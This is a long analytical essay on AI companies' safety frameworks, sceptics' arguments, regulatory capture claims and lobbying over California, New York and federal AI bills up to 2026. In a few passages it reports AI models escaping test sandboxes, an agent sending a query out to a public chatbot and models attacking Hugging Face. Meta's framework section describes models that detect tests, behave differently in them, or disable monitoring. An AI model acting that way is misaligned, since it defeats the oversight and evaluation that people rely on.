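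If-then commitments were meant to put safeguards in place before anything went wrong. A company that waits for an accident acts only after the failure, and with a model that could help make a biological weapon, there may be no small accident to learn from first.

OpenAI has partly put its practice in writing since it paused. On 28 September, with the pause still in force, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company believed it was entering an era in which structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working on the framework to codify this. In November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

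OpenAI has also made a version of Anthropic's argument about acting alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary produced partly with AI, the company said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI proposed common thresholds, with every developer required to show adequate safeguards at each one before going further. It left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass it.

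## Companies and investors that dispute the danger

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*). That month Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry uses, said on CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Executives and investors had been calling the danger exaggerated since well before any company published a safety framework.

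Some companies and investors call the danger of AI science fiction, and some say there is no evidence for it. Others question the motives of the people who warn about it, or point to a danger they think matters more. The same speaker often moves from one argument to another, but each needs a different answer.

### "Like you see in the movies"

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told an Nvidia conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might arrive in the far future, but thought the problem was too distant to work on and that lost jobs deserved the attention. In a live video in July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), answered a question about Elon Musk's warnings. He said that people who "drum up these doomsday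 scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible", because AI would save lives by diagnosing diseases and driving cars. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

The argument that dangerous AI is too far off to worry about can become outdated. In a July 2025 letter, reprinted by VentureBeat, Zuckerberg said that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "now in sight". Someone who believes this may still think the danger is small, but can no longer dismiss it as remote by comparing it to overcrowding on Mars.

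Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. His argument, which does not depend on dates, is that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, that engineers will choose the goals of the systems they build, and that those systems will become safe the way jet engines did, through repeated design improvements.

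On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a profound category error" (Andreessen, 2023). He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is code that people own and control, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

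Researchers who worry about accidents don't assume the machine is alive. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes an imaginary cleaning robot that turns off its own vision because of the way its designer wrote the reward. The OpenAI agent that got a query out to a public chatbot in September 2026 was trying to complete a search task. A system can get around a barrier without wanting anything in the human sense, so Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't address the worry about accidents. Neither case shows that such a system could kill everyone. LeCun's argument is stronger because he accepts that the systems will have goals, which leaves a dispute about whether engineers can set those goals reliably.

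### Demands for evidence

Andreessen also called the extinction claim unscientific, asking what hypothesis anyone could test and how people would know that they were "getting into a danger zone". Both questions are fair. Company safety frameworks, the first of which appeared three months later, help answer the second by naming the abilities that would count as dangerous. The answer is still incomplete because Anthropic later found that its tests for those abilities were often ambiguous.

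Andreessen considered five risks and rejected four: extinction, damage to society from harmful output, mass unemployment and extreme inequality. He accepted the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Because hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, he wanted governments to enforce existing law and to use AI for defence. Most frameworks deal mainly with this harm, so Andreessen and the companies that publish them disagree less about misuse than his tone suggests. They differ on whether a developer should have to take precautions before a crime happens.

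LeCun disputes the danger on technical grounds. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S.", and that the language models behind chatbots were less intelligent than a cat because they lacked lasting memory, real reasoning and a grasp of the physical world. His claim about reasoning has held up poorly. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) described the problem as widely considered the hardest unsolved one in mathematics. The proof is little evidence of whether people can keep control of such a system, though, so LeCun could still be right about the danger even if he underestimated the models.

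LeCun kept his view when he left Meta, which suggests that his employer was not the reason for it. But the company he founded is betting that language models are a dead end, so he now has a commercial stake in the claim that they are limited. Huang and the people who warn about AI while selling it deserve the same scrutiny.

According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Huang accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate and said that companies should put engineers to work on them, but he complained that the public warnings had no basis in science and frightened people unnecessarily. He repeated this complaint all week. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reported him calling predictions of doom hurtful, and a day later Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported him calling AI fears a "distraction".

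"A 0% chance" is also a prediction, and Huang offered no more evidence for it than he says the other side has. Someone could also agree with him about 2030 and still worry about 2040. Nvidia's conduct fits his more moderate remarks. Hong (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that by October the company was working on ways to stop AI agents from breaking into other systems.

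### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described two kinds of supporter for American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, backed them because they gained a day without competition. Andreessen applied the idea to AI, using national Prohibition as his example. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software, whose code and models anyone may use. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he wrote, reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but Congress passed a law under which those banks grew much larger.

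Andreessen claimed that many sincere campaigners are bootleggers too, since universities and charities pay them to study the danger. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, pointed out that Andreessen never examined his own motives, although his firm invests in AI companies and he will get richer if AI succeeds. Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

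In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stirring up fear that AI could cause human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

The most consequential accuser was David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media). Sacks answered on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

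Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a long rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic. Gizmodo directed the same charge at Sacks, because he had made much of his fortune from technology companies and was now advising the government on them.

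Huang was criticizing Anthropic before the 2026 interviews. At a Paris conference in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and accused him of thinking AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei said he had never claimed this and called it an outrageous lie. The two companies also have opposing interests, because Anthropic supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which reduce Nvidia's sales. By June 2026 Huang was calling the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Amodei's best-known forecast covered only half of entry-level office jobs.

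### The capture argument, step by step

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for rules on advanced AI.
2. Their warnings make lawmakers more likely to pass such rules.
3. The rules burden start-ups and open-source developers more heavily, for their size, than large companies.
4. The large companies know this and give the warnings partly for that reason.
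5. Therefore the rules will protect large companies from competition, and the warnings are a means to that end.

The first three steps are enough to show that the rules would favour large companies, but only the fourth supports an accusation of bad faith. None of the four is evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen concedes this when he writes that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

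Some evidence supports the second step, since Rishi Sunak cited the developers' warnings when he announced Britain's AI Safety Institute. The third step depends on the text of each rule. The licences that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 would support it if they covered small firms, because a newcomer would need permission to compete. California's SB 53 fits it badly because the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei wrote in his rebuttal that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller developers. Start-ups might still lose indirectly if the law led large developers to stop giving models away. The law also places the smallest burden on companies that already had safety frameworks, including Anthropic, which modestly supports Sacks's argument.

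The fourth step is about intentions, so the best evidence would be internal. A memo showing that a company valued a rule for its effect on rivals would strongly support this step. If a company kept supporting rules that bound itself and spared smaller firms, that would count against it, so lobbying records are the most useful public evidence. Altman warned about AI before OpenAI existed, which weakens the idea that he invented the danger to get regulation, but a sincere person can also see a commercial advantage. In a few years, researchers could check whether fewer new developers appeared after the rules took effect.

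Huang has also made a different accusation that is easy to confuse with this one. Hong quotes him as saying that the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". On that view, they want less regulation and are using the warnings to escape responsibility. Huang did not name the laws in the remarks Hong reports, but antitrust law could be one of them, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break it. Checking the charge would require finding a company that asked for such an exemption and seeing what it offered in return.

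Regulatory capture can also mean having no rules. Nvidia sells more chips when developers move faster, and Andreessen's firm profits when start-ups face fewer obligations. According to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, Huang wants the government to rely on existing law, and President Trump had rejected calls for new AI rules on the same ground a week earlier. Their agreement does not prove influence, but anyone who doubts a company's warnings because of its financial interests should doubt its reassurances for the same reason.

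### China and concentrated power

Andreessen's last argument was that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese dominance. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could, with no restrictions on open source. Rules could cause the United States to fall behind an authoritarian rival. That is a reason to accept the danger of AI, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. If people could lose control of an advanced system, the risk would exist whether the system was Chinese or American.

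Zuckerberg worries instead about who controls AI. In July 2026 he called it "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to serve everyone's values at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). The next month, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that he was surprised to find so much "doom" among developers and could not see why anyone who believed it would rush to build AI. He thought that giving a few institutions extreme power, supposedly for safety, was itself the danger, and that safety would come from spreading the technology widely.

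This argument is relevant because some proposals for controlling AI would concentrate power, but it is a weaker answer to the risk of losing control of AI. A balance of power among people keeps them in charge only if they can control their AI systems, and spreading a dangerous ability also gives it to people who would misuse it. The argument also suits Meta's business. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed.

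### Meta's change of position

Meta is the best example of a sceptical company adopting the practices of companies it disagrees with. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published the framework they required in February 2025, while LeCun was still its chief scientist. Meta (2025) left out loss of control, explaining that it did not want to spread its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present.

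In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He objected to the rules, so the refusal is poor evidence of what Meta believed about catastrophic risk from AI. Meta still had to meet the Act's obligations by other means.

Then, in April 2026, Meta published a second version under a new title, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

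| | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What puts a model at the top level | It would "uniquely enable" an attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | The same, or continued development could "substantially contribute" to any of the listed dangers |
| Label for the response | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
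| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | Meta may publish a model's weights if the framework's conditions allow |

Meta now defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world. It watches for two failures that could lead to this. In one, Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before release, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. In the other, it can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitoring or learns to avoid it. Meta added that it would be unrealistic to assume that such a system would always do what its makers intended.

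It is unclear whether Meta has weakened its pledge to pause, although the new label suggests a retreat and the Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped such pledges. In 2025 Meta promised not to develop a top-level model further until it had "identified" adequate safeguards. In 2026 it promised to continue only once it had put safeguards in place and shown that they worked. The second condition is stricter, but elsewhere in the same document Meta says only that the risk must be "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

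Outside pressure explains most of the revision, which makes it mainly a case of what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive isomorphism. California's SB 53, which took effect three months earlier, counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user among the catastrophic risks that a framework must address. Meta's first version did not address that risk. Other additions also follow the law closely, such as summaries for the authorities of the risks from models used inside the company, and an anonymous channel for employees who see a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase taken from the statute. Meta's thresholds do not cover manipulation, which is in the European code but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

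Some of Meta's leaders are evidently more persuaded of the danger than others. In 2025 Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI and Google, where work on AI risk was normal, and made Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. After the Anthropic employee published the Riemann proof, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. Giella reports that Wang also criticised colleagues in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. No law required Wang to say this, and his view fits poorly with Zuckerberg's complaint about doom three months earlier.

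Meta also had less to lose by accepting the danger than it once did. Publishing model weights was central to its strategy in 2023, and rules about dangerous models threatened that strategy. In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the model it launched alongside the new framework.

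Symbolic adoption is harder to rule out, because nothing has yet tested the new rules. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy needed to pose a loss-of-control risk, so the new section required nothing of that release. The institute's reviewers judged the industry's efforts of this kind, including Meta's, "entirely inadequate" and recommended that Meta set up a way to audit whether it follows its framework. Meta's chief AI officer is responsible for building the models and also helps decide how dangerous they are.

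The only sign of a real sacrifice by these companies and investors is a post of 15 September, in which Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta had delayed Muse, its personal agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards AI that improves itself. If both statements are true, Meta, whose chief executive mocks the warnings about AI, has made a sacrifice that some of the companies issuing those warnings have not. Meta has not published the dates of the delay or a breakdown of its computing power, so outsiders cannot check either statement.

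## What companies did when binding rules were proposed

Between 2024 and 2026, American lawmakers and officials proposed several rules on catastrophic risk from AI, and each time the large developers had to decide whether to support duties that would apply to them. Their decisions help test two suspicions about companies that warn of danger. The first, known as the capture argument, is that they warn in order to obtain rules that favour them, in which case they should have asked for binding rules that weighed more heavily on their rivals. The second is that they warn because doing so requires little of them, and then resist any rule that binds them. If so, their support should have shrunk as the duties grew.

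### SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take safety measures before training, be able to shut a model down, pay for a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the essay *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*.

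OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had asked the Senate to consider licences for the most powerful models, and SB 1047 did not require a licence. Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's request, which was made to Congress. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when actual regulation was proposed.

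Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, because they could be liable for what other people did with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organized a letter from founders who feared it would hurt young companies. But Elon Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

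Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked Wiener to drop a planned new regulator and the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. This was weaker than the public support the essay attributes to the company.

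Amodei has since described a larger role. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, he wrote in December 2026 that he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that all the others hated the bill. He said he had drafted several alternative structures for it himself, written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and phoned the governor. He was defending Anthropic's record on legislation when he gave this account, but the letters from 2024 support its outline. Anthropic made the bill less strict and more likely to pass.

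Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to the veto message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

This episode is hard to reconcile with the capture argument. The bill spared small developers, and the governor criticized it for that. It also threatened open models, which would have hurt Meta badly. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, so they stood to gain from this, but both opposed the bill.

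### SB 53, signed in 2025

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which KQED says Wiener had softened to overcome industry pushback. The law relied on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing and left out SB 1047's requirements on shutdown, training and audits. Companies had to report an incident within 15 days, but only if it killed or injured somebody or caused catastrophic harm.

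The law also leaves out incidents during safety evaluations, so it did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened while the company was testing its models' hacking ability.

The companies were much friendlier to this bill. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had accepted federal testing or the European code of practice. Meta launched a political committee in California to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and a month later, after Newsom signed the bill, called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz continued to object to states regulating how companies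 develop AI.

The trade group Chamber of Progress, which Google, Amazon and Meta support, lobbied against SB 1047 and later concluded that "SB 53 does not impose any meaningful safety duty". The essay takes this as confirmation that the industry got what it wanted. It could also have been a complaint, since a group that dislikes a law has a reason to call it pointless.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced much of the text with language close to California's SB 53, and the final version had a maximum penalty of $3 million.

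Across these bills, the companies' support rose as the duties shrank, which is what the second suspicion predicts. Illinois is a partial exception. Its SB 315 requires outside audits, though the auditors check a company's safety framework and do not test its models. Amodei writes that after SB 53 Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes the company played a key part in passing the Illinois bill. OpenAI also backed the Illinois audits in May 2026, the first time it had endorsed such a requirement.

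### The federal order of May 2026

Federal rules were even weaker. President Joe Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, before it had applied to any model. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to discourage states from enforcing their own AI laws, by suing them and withholding broadband funding. Andreessen Horowitz publicly celebrated the order.

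Officials became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. According to CSIS, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order to ensure such models were proven safe before release.

Officials drafted a voluntary order under which companies could give the government up to 90 days to examine a new model before releasing it. On a Wednesday evening in May, the White House invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, but it cancelled the event by Thursday morning. According to the essay, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk had each spoken with Trump overnight, and David Sacks, the investor who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, had told officials that the order was "just something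 doomers wanted". Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it", and said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

The essay reports that Zuckerberg and Musk spoke with Trump but not what they said, so it documents only Sacks's objection. OpenAI supported the order, but this was a small commitment because the order was voluntary and the company already had an agreement to let the government test its models.

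CSIS reports that after the cancellation, the administration issued an order in June that was still voluntary and let participating companies give the government early access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI also signed testing agreements that spring. xAI had thus accepted early testing around the time that Musk reportedly intervened against an order inviting companies to do the same.

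### Three bills in Congress and a leaked draft

Congress was already working on a broader law. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden, or preempted, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It set duties that varied with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

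On 15 September Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* noted that the company had never before supported a federal audit requirement. At that stage the bill would also have overridden state laws such as the Illinois one, so it offered OpenAI something in return.

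The next day Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organizations asked the Senate's leaders for much more. They wanted binding government safety standards, compulsory audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Lawmakers moved towards these demands in the autumn, and by early December there were three serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table sets them beside a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately.

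| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Independent organizations | The new regulator could block it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | A developer would need approval before release | Remain |
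| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block it, and models would have to meet government standards | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Evaluators that certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court | Overridden, where they govern frontier AI |

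The SAFE AI Act would also let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to others. Its main weakness is that most measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. In its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October, Anthropic proposed overriding state rules. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI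 safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes several objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

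Hashim and others concluded that Anthropic had put its own protection ahead of the public's, and the instructions to the court support that conclusion. The draft's high bar for blocking a model may also have an innocent explanation. In June 2026 the government had used export controls to bar anyone who was not an American citizen from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That experience gave the company a reason to want a judge to review the Commerce Department's decisions, and judges routinely review government orders.

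Anthropic's explanations of its draft AI safety bill do not fit together well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the draft was criticized, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said it translated the company's ideas into legislative language but left out some of what the company wanted. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would change the draft. In December Amodei wrote that the text was not even a first draft of a full bill, that its preemption clause was too broad and that he had never read it. He took responsibility for the mistakes.

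Anthropic's draft bill could have shown what the company would accept even if it was written hastily. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers understand a bill circulated by a company as a request, so a weak draft can limit what they ask for later.

By then, lawmakers accepted the danger more readily than they trusted the companies. Senator Schiff welcomed the fact that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and cited warnings from both executives and experts in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also took the warnings seriously, but said that "No industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). She pointed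 out that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments.

### The positions side by side

A dash marks a company with no clear public position on record.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal order (May 2026) | Bills in Congress (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, and asked for federal rules instead | Did not endorse, and asked that federal or European compliance count | Supported | Supported parts of the original FRONTIER Act, including audits |
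| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Invited to the signing | Circulated its own draft, and promised to revise it |
| Google | Opposed | A trade group it supports said the law imposed no meaningful duty | Invited to the signing | – |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after the signing | Zuckerberg spoke with Trump before the cancellation | – |
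| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it | Andreessen Horowitz objected to state rules on development | Sacks called it unnecessary | Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign for a single national law |

### Money for elections

Since 2025 the industry has also spent heavily on elections. Most of the money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The network wants one national framework in place of state laws, and it ran attack ads against a co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* puts the network's funds at $140 million.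 The essay is wrong that the network backed the fight against SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed that bill eleven months before the network started.

Meta runs its own committees. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

On the other side, Anthropic announced that month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its leaders, the former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all. Leading the Future and Meta together had about ten times as much as Anthropic gave, and about three times as much as Public First Action hoped to raise. These amounts date from before the autumn campaign, so the final totals for the November elections are probably higher.

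Anthropic's gift cost it real money and went to candidates likely to vote for rules on the company. It doesn't seem to have made Carson agree with Anthropic on policy. He also heads ARI, which asked the Senate in September for government-set standards and protection for state laws, and Anthropic's draft included neither.

In 2026 OpenAI endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a network that attacked a sponsor of New York's bill. Brockman is entitled to his own politics, but a legislator trying to work out what OpenAI wanted would have had reason to consider both the company's endorsements and his funding.

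### A study of influence in the news

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft University of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University looked for corporate influence more systematically. They began with 27 patterns of "corporate capture", a broader idea than regulatory capture, and compared them with techniques that tobacco, drug and oil companies have used. They then searched 100 news stories from 2023 to 2025 about four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 249 cases of these patterns.

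One of the most common patterns in the study was "narrative capture", meaning attempts to sway officials by shaping how people talk about an issue. The main themes were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. Another common pattern was "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The study also found former policymakers moving to jobs at AI companies, retaliation against whistleblowers, large political donations and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated.

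Anyone can check news stories, which makes them a convenient source, but they cover only what reporters saw. Amodei's drafting work on SB 1047 became widely known when he described it more than two years later, so a study based on 2024 news coverage would have missed most of it. Companies that get more press attention also tend to have more cases counted, so a high count could reflect fame as much as influence. The four events were European negotiations and international summits, so they leave out California and Washington, where most of the fights over binding rules took place.

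The study can't show how typical capture is, because the researchers searched for signs of it and did not count the occasions when a company accepted a rule against its interests. It also can't show whether an argument coded as narrative capture was a tactic, since people who say a rule would slow innovation may believe it, sometimes correctly. The researchers say that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

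The study offers some evidence against the capture argument. The dominant message in the coverage was that regulation is harmful, which is what a company says when it is resisting rules. A company that wanted rules to burden its competitors would more likely have stressed the dangers of AI.

### Which explanation fits

The suspicion that companies warn about AI but resist binding rules fits OpenAI best, at least until 2026. Altman asked Congress for licences, but OpenAI then opposed a state bill that was milder on licensing and did not endorse an even weaker one. OpenAI said this was because it wanted federal rules, and its later conduct is consistent with that. But it endorsed federal audits two months after its own models had attacked another company, so its conduct is equally consistent with conceding only what it could no longer prevent.

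The usual capture argument fits badly, because the laws that passed put their main duties on large developers, and the companies that warned about AI risk did not campaign for rules that would have crushed small ones. A narrower version fits better, in which companies may use their standing as responsible developers to obtain a mild law that displaces a stricter one. Anthropic's October draft fits this version, since it would have replaced state laws with a federal system that had no power to set standards. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act while it still contained preemption also fits, to a lesser degree. In this version the rule is valuable to the company because it protects the company from other rules, so the two suspicions are almost the same.

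Anthropic's work in the states fits neither pattern. The company says it sought laws stronger than SB 53 in five states and helped to pass one in a sixth, and it paid $20 million to support candidates who might vote for more. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), critics responded to Amodei's December post by saying that he wanted strict rules to suppress open-source models that threaten Anthropic's business. That is possible, because developers can't withdraw a model once anyone can download it, which makes some safety duties harder for open developers to meet. But the stronger bills mainly add audits and incident reports, which also burden Anthropic. Anthropic also wrote the October draft, so its record supports different conclusions depending on the legislature.

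Musk doesn't fit either. He warned about AI for a decade and supported SB 1047, which would have bound his own company, then reportedly intervened before Trump cancelled a non-binding order. Neither explanation covers Meta or Andreessen Horowitz, because both apply only to companies that warn about AI. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz mostly said that the danger was exaggerated and opposed the rules, so their lobbying matched their words, though Meta had signed voluntary commitments that it did not want to become law.

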